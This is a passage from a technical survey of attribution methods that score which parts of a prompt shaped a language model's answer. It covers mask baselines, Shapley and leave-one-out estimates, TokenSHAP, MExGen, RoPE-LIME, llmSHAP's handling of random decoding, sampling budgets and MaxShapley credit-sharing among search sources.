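The argument is right in principle. To predict "milk" when the word before "with" is masked, a model should weigh all the words that could be there. With perfect training, its prediction would equal the average over the vocabulary, P(y\* | a, b). A learned mask could therefore give in one run what Shilpika and colleagues compute with one run for each word in the vocabulary. The same limit on scores for predictable words would apply.

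Having a mask token is not enough, because fine-tuning may never apply it to prompts. According to *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the usual procedure masks only the answer. Even a diffusion model is then not trained on masked prompts, at least in this last stage of training. Steerling-8B and the model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) avoid the problem because their fine-tuning masks prompts as well.

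Extra masks can lower a model's accuracy even when the model is familiar with masks. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave diffusion models 50 short examples, ten of which showed the rule needed for the answer. They added extra masks after the one-word answer's position and scored only that answer. The extra masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 and 27 percentage points in two versions of LLaDA, compared with 3 and 10 points for repeated dots. Dream, a diffusion model built from an ordinary language model, lost only 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

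These masks stood for text still to be written, so the result is only indirect evidence about attribution, where masks replace words removed from a prompt. Masking a single word may do little harm, but the risk is greater for Shapley values and for long passages, which can require dozens of masks at once.

Steerling-8B's published input scores come from Integrated Gradients, which here starts from the mask instead of from zero and also uses points between the mask and the word. The developers describe these points as states the model has seen in training, but training includes only the mask and the word themselves, not blends of the two. Replacing the word with the mask and running the model again would fit their argument better. Their four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't test whether the mask improves input scores.

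Placeholders can still be useful in ordinary models if the conclusion stays the same when the placeholder changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which presents a family of gradient methods, tested attribution rankings by setting the embeddings of the removed tokens to zero, then repeated the whole benchmark with padding tokens. One of the new methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its ranking against the older methods stayed the same on the LLaMA and Qwen models. This supports the comparison between methods but doesn't show that either placeholder is neutral, since individual scores may still change.

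### Removing information and keeping inputs familiar

Image researchers face the same problem when they cover pixels with grey patches or blur them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of replacing pixels in photographs, including constant colours, noise and local averages. They used the drop in the classifier's raw class scores to measure how much information each replacement removed. They measured how unfamiliar the altered image was by its distance to the closest known image in the classifier's internal representation.

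Replacements that removed more information also made the images less like familiar ones. The classifier often predicted a class confidently even when the entire image consisted of replacement pixels, so a patch that looks empty to a person can still affect the prediction.

Filling the gap with realistic content has the opposite problem. In one example, a classifier recognises a husky from the snow behind it. If a generative model fills in the missing background, it adds more snow and restores the information the analyst wanted to remove. If it fills in the missing dog, it adds snow there too. Picard and colleagues conclude that a baseline should not depend on the image. They built one by searching for an image that brings the activations before the classifier's last layer to zero. It gave a better balance than the existing replacements, so the trade-off is common among current methods but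 not inevitable.

As in the husky example, averaging over possible replacements puts a removed word back when the other words imply it, so predictable words score near zero. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to know which words the model uses, but not for one who wants to know what a word adds to the others.

The measured trade-off carries over less well to text, partly because it depends on two measures designed for image classifiers. A photograph also has a fixed number of pixels, whereas a sentence can be deleted from a document. Deleting it can remove all its information and still leave ordinary text, unless a later sentence refers back to it. Single words are closer to the image case, since deleting one breaks the grammar and a natural replacement adds information of its own. The choice of baseline should therefore matter more for token scores than for ContextCite's sentence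 scores.

### The empty prompt

Computing Shapley values also requires v(∅), the value when every feature is missing. An empty prompt is a valid input to a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer even when given only a token that marks the beginning of the text. v(∅) is the baseline for the scores, which add up to v(N) − v(∅).

When every word is removed, each removal method leaves a different empty prompt. Deletion leaves nothing, placeholders leave a row of padding tokens, and averaging covers every prompt of the same length. Suppose "milk" has probability 0.5 after the full coffee prompt, 0.00002 after an empty one and 0.001 after five padding tokens. With log-probabilities, the credit for the five words totals ln(0.5/0.00002) = 10.1 under deletion and ln(0.5/0.001) = 6.2 with padding. The total is more than a third smaller with padding, even though the words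 and the answer are the same. Qin and colleagues report the output for the fully masked input as a separate term, which at least makes the starting point visible. Leave-one-out avoids the issue because it never removes the whole prompt.

The starting point, v(∅), is easier to interpret when only part of the prompt is eligible for credit. If an analyst removes every sentence of a document but keeps the user's question, v(∅) measures how likely the model is to give the same answer without the document. The Shapley values then divide what the document added among its sentences. In a chat system, removing the user's whole message leaves the system prompt and the formatting around the message. The model may then greet the user, so the probability of the original answer is a poor measure of the information the model already had.

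## Comparing answers by their text: TokenSHAP and MExGen

Many closed models return text without its probability, so an analyst can't rescore their answers. The analyst can instead remove part of the prompt, have the model answer again and compare the new answer with the original. The comparison has to produce a number, which requires what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer, a function that turns an answer into a number. The choice of scalarizer affects the attribution scores as much as the choice of removal baseline does.

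### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, compare answers by the words they share. Their method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer the full prompt.
2. Delete each token in turn, then pick further subsets of the tokens at random.
3. Have the model answer each shortened prompt.
4. Compute the similarity between each new answer and the original.
5. For each token, subtract the average similarity without it from the average similarity with it.
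6. Normalise the scores.

The similarity uses TF-IDF vectors, which list how often each word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The measure ignores word order and treats synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated words.

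Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the scores by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. A good method should give the inserted words less credit than the original ones. The average gap in credit between original and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for Llama 3's own ratings of the words, and 0.017 for random scores.

This is weak evidence. Random scores should show no gap on average, so their gap of 0.017 is probably due to chance, and TokenSHAP's gap is only 0.016 larger. The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor error bars for the gaps. An inserted word can also change the model's answer, in which case it should receive credit.

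### Why the difference of averages is not a Shapley value

A Shapley value averages marginal contributions with equal total weight on each coalition size. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call their scores Shapley values, but if every subset is equally likely, the difference between the two averages estimates the Banzhaf value, as it does in ContextCite without the penalty.

The result is different again if the only subsets are those with one token deleted. Write s(i) for the similarity after deleting token i, and s̄ for the average of these similarities over all n tokens. Token i is missing from just one subset, so:

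score(i) = average of s(j) over all j ≠ i − s(i) = n/(n − 1) × (s̄ − s(i))

The original answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the leave-one-out score for token i is 1 − s(i). TokenSHAP's score is therefore n/(n − 1) times the difference between the token's leave-one-out score and the average leave-one-out score. TokenSHAP's scores always sum to zero, and a token whose removal has no effect gets a negative score whenever removing some other token lowers the similarity.

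For the prompt "capital of Peru", the following invented scores measure how similar the answer to each partial prompt is to the answer to the full prompt. "Peru" alone scores 0.7, "capital" alone scores 0.4, the two together score 1, and an empty prompt scores 0. Adding "of" never changes the answer.

| Word | Similarity after deleting it | Leave-one-out | TokenSHAP, one-word deletions only | TokenSHAP, all seven non-empty subsets | Shapley |
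|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Peru" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| "capital" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| "of" | 1.0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0 |

With one-word deletions, "capital" gets zero although it matters, and "of" gets −0.45 although it doesn't. Using all seven non-empty subsets doesn't fully correct this. The algorithm leaves out the empty prompt, counting 2ⁿ − 1 subsets instead of 2ⁿ, which raises the average similarity for prompts without "of". Including the empty prompt would give the Banzhaf values, which equal the Shapley values here because only two words have any effect. The omission makes little difference for long prompts.

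### The printed algorithm and the code

The algorithm printed in the paper uses only one-token deletions. It starts with the n subsets that each leave out one token, then adds N − n random subsets, where N is the smaller of n and the requested share of all subsets. Since N can't exceed n, it never adds any. This is probably a misprint, because the preprint reports that accuracy changed with the share of subsets sampled.

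A version of the TokenSHAP code adapted for classifying financial news, which carries the original authors' copyright notice, uses only one-token deletions by default and adds random subsets on request. The usage example on the TokenSHAP package page doesn't request random subsets, so it would also run only the deletions if the package has the same default.

The adaptation rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the Peru example, this turns 0.45, 0 and −0.45 into 1, 0.5 and 0. Rescaling the leave-one-out scores would give the same values, so with the default settings a user gets rescaled leave-one-out scores. The rescaling removes the negative score for "of", but it also hides the size of the effects, since the highest-scoring word gets 1 even if no word changes the answer much.

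When a user asks for random subsets, the adaptation picks a size between 1 and n − 1, each equally likely, and then a subset of that size. This resembles the Shapley weighting but doesn't reproduce it. In a 20-token prompt, the random subsets that contain a given token have 13 tokens on average, while those without it have 7. Longer prompts usually produce answers closer to the original, so even a useless token gets a positive score. If the tokens' effects simply add up, that score is about a quarter of the total effect before normalisation.

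According to Horovicz and Goldshmidt, random subsets improved on one-token deletions only when the method sampled at least 40% of all subsets, which is 409 answers for a ten-token prompt and about 419,000 for a 20-token prompt. They measured accuracy against "true Shapley values", but the only formula they give for a score is the difference of averages, so the values they compared against may not have been actual Shapley values. Permutation sampling with the same similarity measure would estimate Shapley values and would need about n answers per pass.

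Deleting single tokens also damages the grammar, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences.

### How the scalarizer changes the explanation

Suppose a user supplies a lease and asks whether tenants may keep a cat. The prompt also contains the instruction "Say what your answer is based on." The model answers, "Yes, based on the lease you provided." An analyst removes the relevant sentence of the lease in one test and the instruction in another. The table gives leave-one-out scores under three scalarizers, with plain word counts in place of TF-IDF weights.

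| Removed text | New answer | Word overlap | Same verdict (1 or 0) | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tenants may keep one cat." | "No, based on the lease you provided." | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Say what your answer is based on." | "Yes." | 0.62 | 0 | 0.24 |

Removing the sentence about cats changes the answer from "yes" to "no", but six of the answer's seven words stay the same, so word overlap gives that sentence a score of only 0.14. The instruction scores more than four times as high because it adds a phrase to the answer. A scalarizer that compares only the yes or no gives all the credit to the sentence about cats.

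The last column rescores the original answer, assuming it has nine tokens, including punctuation. Without the sentence about cats, the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Without the instruction, the probability that a comma follows "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The two changes get similar scores because log-probability doesn't distinguish content from wording.

These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. TokenSHAP's similarity score suits an analyst who wants to know what shaped the wording, but it can miss the most important change in a short factual answer.

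### MExGen's scalarizers

MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models), the framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues published in full in 2025, lets the analyst choose the scalarizer. They tested six:

| Scalarizer | What it measures | Needs the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original answer's tokens | Yes |
| Sim | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers | No |
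| BERT | How well the tokens of the two answers match, using embeddings that depend on context | No |
| BART | Probability that a second model writes the original answer when given the new one | No |
| SUMM | The same, with a summarisation model | No |
| Log NLI | Log-odds that the original answer implies the new one, according to a second model | No |

Log Prob is a form of rescoring, and the other five require new answers. Log Prob needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some services return only the few most likely tokens, which may not include the original answer's tokens after a deletion.

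Log NLI comes closest to checking the verdict in the lease example, because "Yes, based on the lease you provided" doesn't imply "No". But it can miss omissions. If the original answer states three facts and the new answer states only one of them, the original still implies the new answer, so the similarity stays high. In an early version of the paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also checked whether the new answer implied the original and combined the two probabilities, which reduces this problem.

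The researchers computed rank correlations between the resulting scores to see how far the scalarizers agree. They used DistilBART, a small summarisation model, on short news summaries, and Flan-T5-Large on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Pair of scalarizers | News summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| BART and SUMM | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT and Sim | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BERT and SUMM | 0.75 | 0.83 |
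| Log Prob and BERT | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Log Prob and BART | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The high agreement between BART and SUMM is unsurprising, since both used the same second model in the early version. Log Prob's correlation with the five text-based scalarizers never exceeded 0.58, so regenerating and comparing text is a poor substitute for rescoring, even with a sophisticated comparison.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked text and measured the effect with three of the scalarizers: Log Prob, BERT and SUMM. Scores usually did best when tested with the scalarizer that produced them, but Log Prob scores also did well when tested with the other two. They recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available. Otherwise they favour BERT, whose results came closest to Log Prob's.

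### From paragraphs to words

Regenerating an answer for every word of a long document is expensive, so MExGen starts with large units and splits only those that matter:

1. Divide the document into paragraphs or sentences and score them.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Select units above a threshold, up to a maximum number.
4. Split these into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and score the mixed set again.

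For a document of 30 sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word in turn takes 600 new answers, while deleting every sentence in turn takes 30. If the analyst then splits three sentences into words, deleting the 27 whole sentences and 60 words in turn takes another 87 answers, for a total of 117. MExGen finds phrases by parsing the grammar of each sentence, so its units are more natural than the model's tokens.

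MExGen can compute the scores at each level in three ways, all requiring computation proportional to the number of units. Leave-one-out takes one new answer per unit. C-LIME, a version of LIME, fits a linear model to about five or ten random deletions per unit and removes only a few units at a time (at most three in the early version). L-SHAP, a local version of the Shapley value, removes a unit together with small groups of its neighbours. In the early version, it removed the unit and up to two others within two places of it, which takes at most 22 answers per unit.

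These limits keep nearly all of the document, so what C-LIME and L-SHAP measure is closer to leave-one-out than to the full Shapley value. If two distant sentences state the same fact, L-SHAP never removes both, and C-LIME only occasionally does. Both sentences may then score too low for MExGen to split either one, as can happen in AttriBoT's paragraph step.

Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) also computed Shapley values for long documents. Their method, TextGenSHAP, speeds up the sampling but needs the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used when only the output text is available.

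### How well MExGen's scores predict changes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which scores spans of tokens. They removed the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the change in the answer. A larger area is better, but the numbers are comparable only within a row. XSUM, like CNN/DM, contains news articles to summarise. All the models date from before 2025.

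| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
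| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, even though PartitionSHAP ran the model at least as many times. Leave-one-out came within 2.5 points of the best method every time and needs far fewer answers than C-LIME, so it is a sensible default for this kind of test. The test removes at most a fifth of the text, which favours methods that also remove little. C-LIME beat Captum's version of LIME on DistilBART with the same units and number of runs, so removing fewer units at a time evidently helped.

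The researchers also asked two newer models to rank the parts of the input themselves. With Log Prob on XSUM, C-LIME scored 18.9 for Granite-3.3-8B and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. With BART as the scalarizer, C-LIME led by 12.7 to 10.5 on XSUM and 14.1 to 13.5 on CNN/DM. C-LIME had an advantage because the same scalarizer produced and tested its scores, while the models' own rankings didn't target any scalarizer. The small lead on CNN/DM therefore may not mean much.

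### What people preferred

In a user study, 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company looked at highlighted news articles with summaries by DistilBART. When asked which highlighting better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose BERT and 35% chose Log Prob. Participants also preferred BERT, by 64% to 31%. They rated C-LIME above L-SHAP on both questions, although the two had performed about equally in the automated tests. A majority of 56% preferred highlighting that went below the sentence level, but the difference was not statistically significant.

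Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that having only text may sometimes lose nothing. The study doesn't show this, because participants couldn't see what the model had used. They could only judge whether the highlighted passages seemed relevant to the summary, and BERT may do well on that because it compares meanings. The researchers acknowledge that they measured perceptions. In the automated tests, Log Prob was more reliable.

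### RoPE-LIME: rescoring with another model

An analyst can also use an open model to score a closed model's answer. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) query the closed model once for an answer. A smaller open model then computes how its predictions for that answer's tokens change across many masked versions of the prompt. This avoids comparing texts and needs no further calls to the closed model.

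The method measures the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The printed formula applies it to two losses, which aren't distributions, so it presumably refers to the token probabilities used to compute them. The method then fits a linear model, as LIME does, giving more weight to masked prompts that are closer to the original. It measures closeness by how far one prompt's tokens would have to move, in an embedding space that includes their positions, to match the other's. The final scores are the absolute values of the coefficients, scaled to sum to one, so they show how strongly a word affects the answer but not whether it makes the answer more or less likely.

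Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that regenerates the answer for every altered prompt. They hand-marked the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions and gave both methods 60 altered prompts per question. With Qwen-8B as the open model, RoPE-LIME matched the marked words with an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE on GPT-4o-mini. Neither method separated the marked words well from the rest, with an AUC of 0.56 for RoPE-LIME and 0.43 for gSMILE, where 0.5 is chance.

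They also tested which sentences to mask, using HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences. Masking varied groups of sentences recovered the marked ones better than masking one at a time:

| Sentences in the context | Questions | F1, varied groups | F1, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
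| 12 or more | 24 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

For each row, the figure for varied groups comes from the best of several settings, chosen on the same questions. This makes little difference in the first four rows, where the top three settings performed almost equally. In the last row, the second-best setting reached only 0.48, so the 0.69 is probably too optimistic.

Both tests compare the scores with human judgements, and neither checks whether the important words for Qwen-8B were also important for GPT-4o-mini. In AttriBoT, small models from another family were somewhat worse stand-ins than small models from the same family, which users of a closed model usually can't run. These users can still check the result by deleting the highest-scoring words and querying the closed model again, which takes only a few extra calls.

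## Random decoding and the cost of repeated sampling

When a method regenerates answers, the same shortened prompt can produce a different answer each time, so using one answer per prompt mixes the effect of the removed text with chance. The usual remedy is to define v(S) as an average over all the answers the model might give. A single answer then gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of v(S). Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, trace the study of games with random payoffs back to 1976. In the earliest model, the players receive promises before anyone knows the payoff and adjustments afterwards. Analysts of language models have an easier task because they can run the same prompt again.

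### Four variants and their axioms

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, compare four ways of computing scores from random answers and ask which Shapley axioms each one satisfies.

| Variant | Where the values come from | Generations for ten features | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A new answer each time a coalition occurs in the Shapley formula | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
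| Cached | One stored answer per coalition | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three | Coalitions that differ only within three neighbouring features | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | The full prompt and ten single removals | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values among features 1 to 3 while keeping all the others in the prompt, then does the same for features 2 to 4, and so on. It then averages each feature's scores. A window of one feature gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the prompt gives Shapley values. Like MExGen's L-SHAP, it misses facts that the prompt states in two distant places.

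Naudot and colleagues show that windows break symmetry using a game with four features and a window of two. The value is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four features, and 0 otherwise, so a and c are interchangeable. The paper gives a score of 1/2 to a and 1/4 to c, but its calculation leaves out the features outside the window, which the printed algorithm keeps. Following the algorithm gives 1 to a and 3/4 to c. These scores still differ, so the conclusion holds. The four scores also sum to 3.25 instead of 2.

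The full variant's symmetry and null-player results are weaker than the table suggests. The null-player proof requires the measured value to be the same with and without the feature in every coalition. With random answers this almost never happens, even for a feature that has no effect. If a prompt has four features and the value of a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.1, such a feature typically scores about 0.06 above or below zero, although its average score over many runs is zero.

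### Why redrawn scores don't add up

With two features, A and B, the Shapley values are:

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

φ(B) = ½ [v(B) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(A)]

In the sum, v(A) and v(B) cancel and leave v(A, B) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. The full variant generates a new answer each time a term occurs, so v(A) might be 0.6 in the first line and 0.8 in the second. The v(A) terms then leave an error of 0.6/2 − 0.8/2 = −0.1. Naudot and colleagues conclude that independent redraws do not guarantee efficiency.

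The proof is correct, but it applies only to a single run. Each answer is an unbiased estimate of its coalition's value, so the errors average to zero over many runs, and the scores still sum to v(N) − v(∅) in expectation.

Permutation sampling also satisfies efficiency exactly within a single run if the program uses the same answer for the value after adding one feature and the value before adding the next. If the values along one order are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the credits are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. They sum to 0.8, the difference between the last value and the first, however noisy the middle values are. The algorithm in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) reuses answers this way. Over several orders, the scores sum to the average value measured for the full prompt minus the average for the empty one. Efficiency therefore fails only when a program draws a new answer for the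 same set of features before adding the next one.

### What a cache hides

Caching satisfies all the axioms because it turns the random game into a fixed one, but it doesn't make any individual score more accurate. The Shapley formula for one feature uses every coalition exactly once, so the score depends on one answer per coalition with or without caching. The full variant generates ten times as many answers for ten features only because it never reuses them across scores.

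The cached scores sum exactly to the difference between two stored answers, one to the full prompt and one to the empty prompt. If every answer has decoding variance σ², this difference has variance 2σ². The sum of the full variant's ten scores has variance 0.46σ², because it averages over many more answers. The full variant therefore gives a better estimate of the true total even though it violates efficiency, but it requires ten times as many answers.

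Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. If a user clears the cache and runs the program again, the scores change, which can't be seen from a single run. They also write that averaging several answers per coalition stabilises the scores without restoring efficiency. That is true if the program computes a new average every time a coalition occurs, but if it stores and reuses the average, the scores add up exactly. With ten features, storing the average of ten answers per coalition takes as many model calls as the full variant and cuts the decoding variance of each score to a tenth.

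An error bound can also leave out the noise in cached estimates. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to find stored memories that mislead a language model agent. It defines the value of a set of memories as the expected correctness of the agent's answer and caches one estimate for each set. Its bound assumes these estimates are exact and covers only the error from sampling 16 orders of the memories. For five memories, the bound allows an error of 0.5, yet the method counts any memory that scores below −0.05 as harmful. Five memories form only 32 sets, so the program could evaluate them all and eliminate the sampling error, leaving the error from decoding, which the bound omits.

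The method still works well in practice, partly because it removes the suspected memories and then checks that the agent answers correctly. In 285 cases with two redundant false memories, it restored the correct answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% for leave-one-out.

Operators can reduce randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly decoding favours the most probable tokens. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which should always give the same answer, but *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how much results vary between runs, found that substantial variance remained at that setting. A cached answer may therefore depend on chance even at temperature 0.

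### The symptom experiment

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on a public dataset of diseases and their symptoms. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, which served as the features, and asked for the most likely condition. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered at a temperature of 0.2. The value of a coalition was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer to that coalition and its answer to the full prompt. The researchers used the full variant's scores as the reference and compared the other variants' scores with them, also by cosine similarity.

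For prompts with 4 to 10 symptoms, the cached scores stayed closest to the reference. Leave-one-out scores fluctuated the most, and scores from a sliding window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the full and cached variants, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the sliding window.

The reference is itself random, which limits what the comparison can show. Cached and full scores have the same decoding noise, so any difference between them reflects chance rather than an effect of caching. A second run of the full variant would probably have differed from the first by about as much. Cosine similarity is also a weak test of agreement when most scores are positive. For example, the scores (3, 2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2, 3) rank the first and last features in opposite order, but their similarity is 0.78.

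The experiment used only one model at a low temperature. It compared answers by their embeddings, which can be similar even when two otherwise identical answers name different diseases. The running times are informative, but the similarity results are weak evidence of how much random decoding distorts scores at ordinary settings.

### One answer per coalition and more orders

An analyst with a fixed budget has to choose between sampling more orders and generating more answers for each coalition. Let M be the number of orders and r the number of answers averaged at each step. A feature's credit varies between orders for two reasons. Its true marginal contribution depends on which features came before it, and the measured values contain decoding noise. Call the variance from the first cause B. Let D be the decoding variance of the difference between two single answers, one with the feature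 and one without it. Averaging r answers divides D by r, and averaging over M independent orders divides everything by M:

variance of the score = (B + D/r) / M

If the budget fixes the product C = M × r, substituting M = C/r gives:

variance of the score = (rB + D) / C

The decoding part doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the budget, but the other part grows with r, so one answer per coalition is best. The table shows this for a budget of C = 128, with invented values of 0.04 for both B and D. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true score.

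| Orders | Answers per coalition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.073 |

*Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) proves the general result for independent, unbiased estimates. If the features' effects are additive, B is zero and how the budget is divided makes no difference. Leave-one-out has no orders to sample, so sampling more answers per prompt is the only way to reduce its noise.

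The rule also works only if a single output gives an unbiased estimate of the value. It fails, for example, when the value is the variance of the model's outputs, which can't be estimated from one output. For such values, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) recommends three draws at each step and as many orders as possible. Comparing whole output distributions can take many more samples per coalition.

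With few features, evaluating every coalition can be better than sampling orders, because each answer contributes to every feature's score. In a test with ten inputs and 54,000 evaluations, *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* found smaller errors with this approach. The number of answers generated for each coalition should then depend on its size. With ten features and one answer per coalition, 91% of the decoding variance in a score comes from the 22 coalitions with zero, one, nine or ten features. Generating ten answers for each of these raises the total from 1,024 to 1,222 and cuts the decoding variance by 82%.

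Other techniques reduce only one of the two variances. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) pairs each sampled coalition with its complement, which makes the estimates less dependent on which coalitions are sampled. This pairing can't reduce decoding noise if the model generates the two answers independently. Coupling the answers by using the same random numbers for both can reduce D.

Estimating the standard error needs no extra generations if the program draws new answers for every order. The variance of a feature's credits across orders, divided by M, estimates the squared standard error, including the error from both decoding and sampling orders. Finding out how much of the error comes from decoding takes more work. Jia and Pei point out that if each run computes its Shapley values exactly, the spread between repeated runs reflects only the randomness of the values. Otherwise,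 it also includes the error from sampling orders.

### The bill for 20 sentences

A prompt with 20 sentences requires 21 values per order, from the empty prompt to the full one. With 128 orders and one answer per value, the model generates 128 × 21 = 2,688 answers. If each has 200 tokens, explaining a single answer takes about 540,000 output tokens. Computing the values of all coalitions would take 1,048,576 answers with a cache and about 21 million with llmSHAP's full variant.

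Leave-one-out needs only 21 answers. An analyst could also use the whole budget of 2,688 answers by generating 128 for each of the 21 prompts. With the variances from the example, the standard error would be about 0.018, compared with 0.025 for the Shapley values. The leave-one-out score is more precise because it measures a single difference rather than an average over many contexts, but it still misses redundant sentences.

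Rescoring the original answer under the same 2,688 prompts takes about as much arithmetic as generating new answers, because the network processes a similar number of tokens. But rescoring is much faster because it handles all 200 tokens of an answer in one pass, while generation runs the network 200 times in succession. Rescoring also has no decoding noise, so D is zero. In the example, 64 orders would then give the same standard error as 128 orders with generated answers, and the program could reuse the value of any coalition that occurs twice. ContextCite needs even fewer passes, as few as 32, because it assumes that few sentences matter. These savings require access to the model's probabilities and apply only when the analyst wants to explain the original wording.

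### A test with known Shapley values

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) tests how many orders a random game requires. It studies robots controlled by a model that receives camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction. Each feature is one type of input during one stage of a task. A coalition's value is the probability that the robot completes the task, but a single run gives only success or failure.

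The researchers checked their estimator on artificial random games small enough to compute the exact Shapley values. In one game the features had independent effects, in another early features affected later ones, and in a third the features interacted. They sampled 2, 6, 12, 24, 128 or 512 orders and repeated each test 64 times. With 128 orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89 in all three games. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error at 128 orders would take about 512 orders.

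An error of 0.03 matters more when there are more features, because the average score is smaller. The robot tasks had between 12 and 24 features, whose scores sum to at most 1, so the average score can't exceed about 0.08 with 12 features or 0.04 with 24. If the error is similar for these tasks, 128 orders can identify the most important features but can't reliably rank the minor ones. Similarity scores for text usually vary less than success-or-failure outcomes, so they may need fewer orders.

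On the simulated robot tasks, Shapley scores were only slightly better than leave-one-out at finding inputs whose removal made the robot fail (0.810 versus 0.780, where higher is better), and the difference could be due to chance. They were better at finding a few inputs that were enough for the robot to succeed, though both methods scored low (0.104 versus 0.017).

### MaxShapley: sharing credit from one answer

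Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid regenerating answers altogether. They want search engines that write answers with a language model to pay the publishers whose pages they use. This requires a score for each page that is cheap enough to compute for ordinary searches. Their method works from the one answer that the user sees:

1. A language model splits the answer into key points and drops redundant ones.
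2. The model rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each key point.
3. For any set of sources, the program takes the best rating for each key point and adds these up, weighted by the importance of the key points.
4. The program computes exact Shapley values for this game.

The value function is:

v(S) = Σⱼ w(j) × max over i in S of support(i, j)

The experiments gave every key point the same weight, w(j). Because Shapley values are additive, the program can treat each key point as a separate game and add the scores. Within one game, it sorts the sources by rating instead of evaluating 2ⁿ coalitions. It then divides the best rating into steps, and the sources that reach a step share it equally. With ratings of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, all three sources share the first 0.3, the top two share the next 0.4, and the best source gets the last 0.3. The scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which sum to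 1.

One question in the experiments asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer has two key points: Shirley Temple played the part, and she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. With invented ratings for three sources, the method gives:

| Source | Rating, film role | Rating, government post | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
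| Article about the film | 1.0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Biography of Temple | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| List of protocol chiefs | 0 | 0.7 | 0.175 |

Leave-one-out with the same value function would assign no credit to the list of protocol chiefs, because the biography supports that key point better. MaxShapley still assigns a share of the credit to a source that repeats information.

### Accuracy and cost

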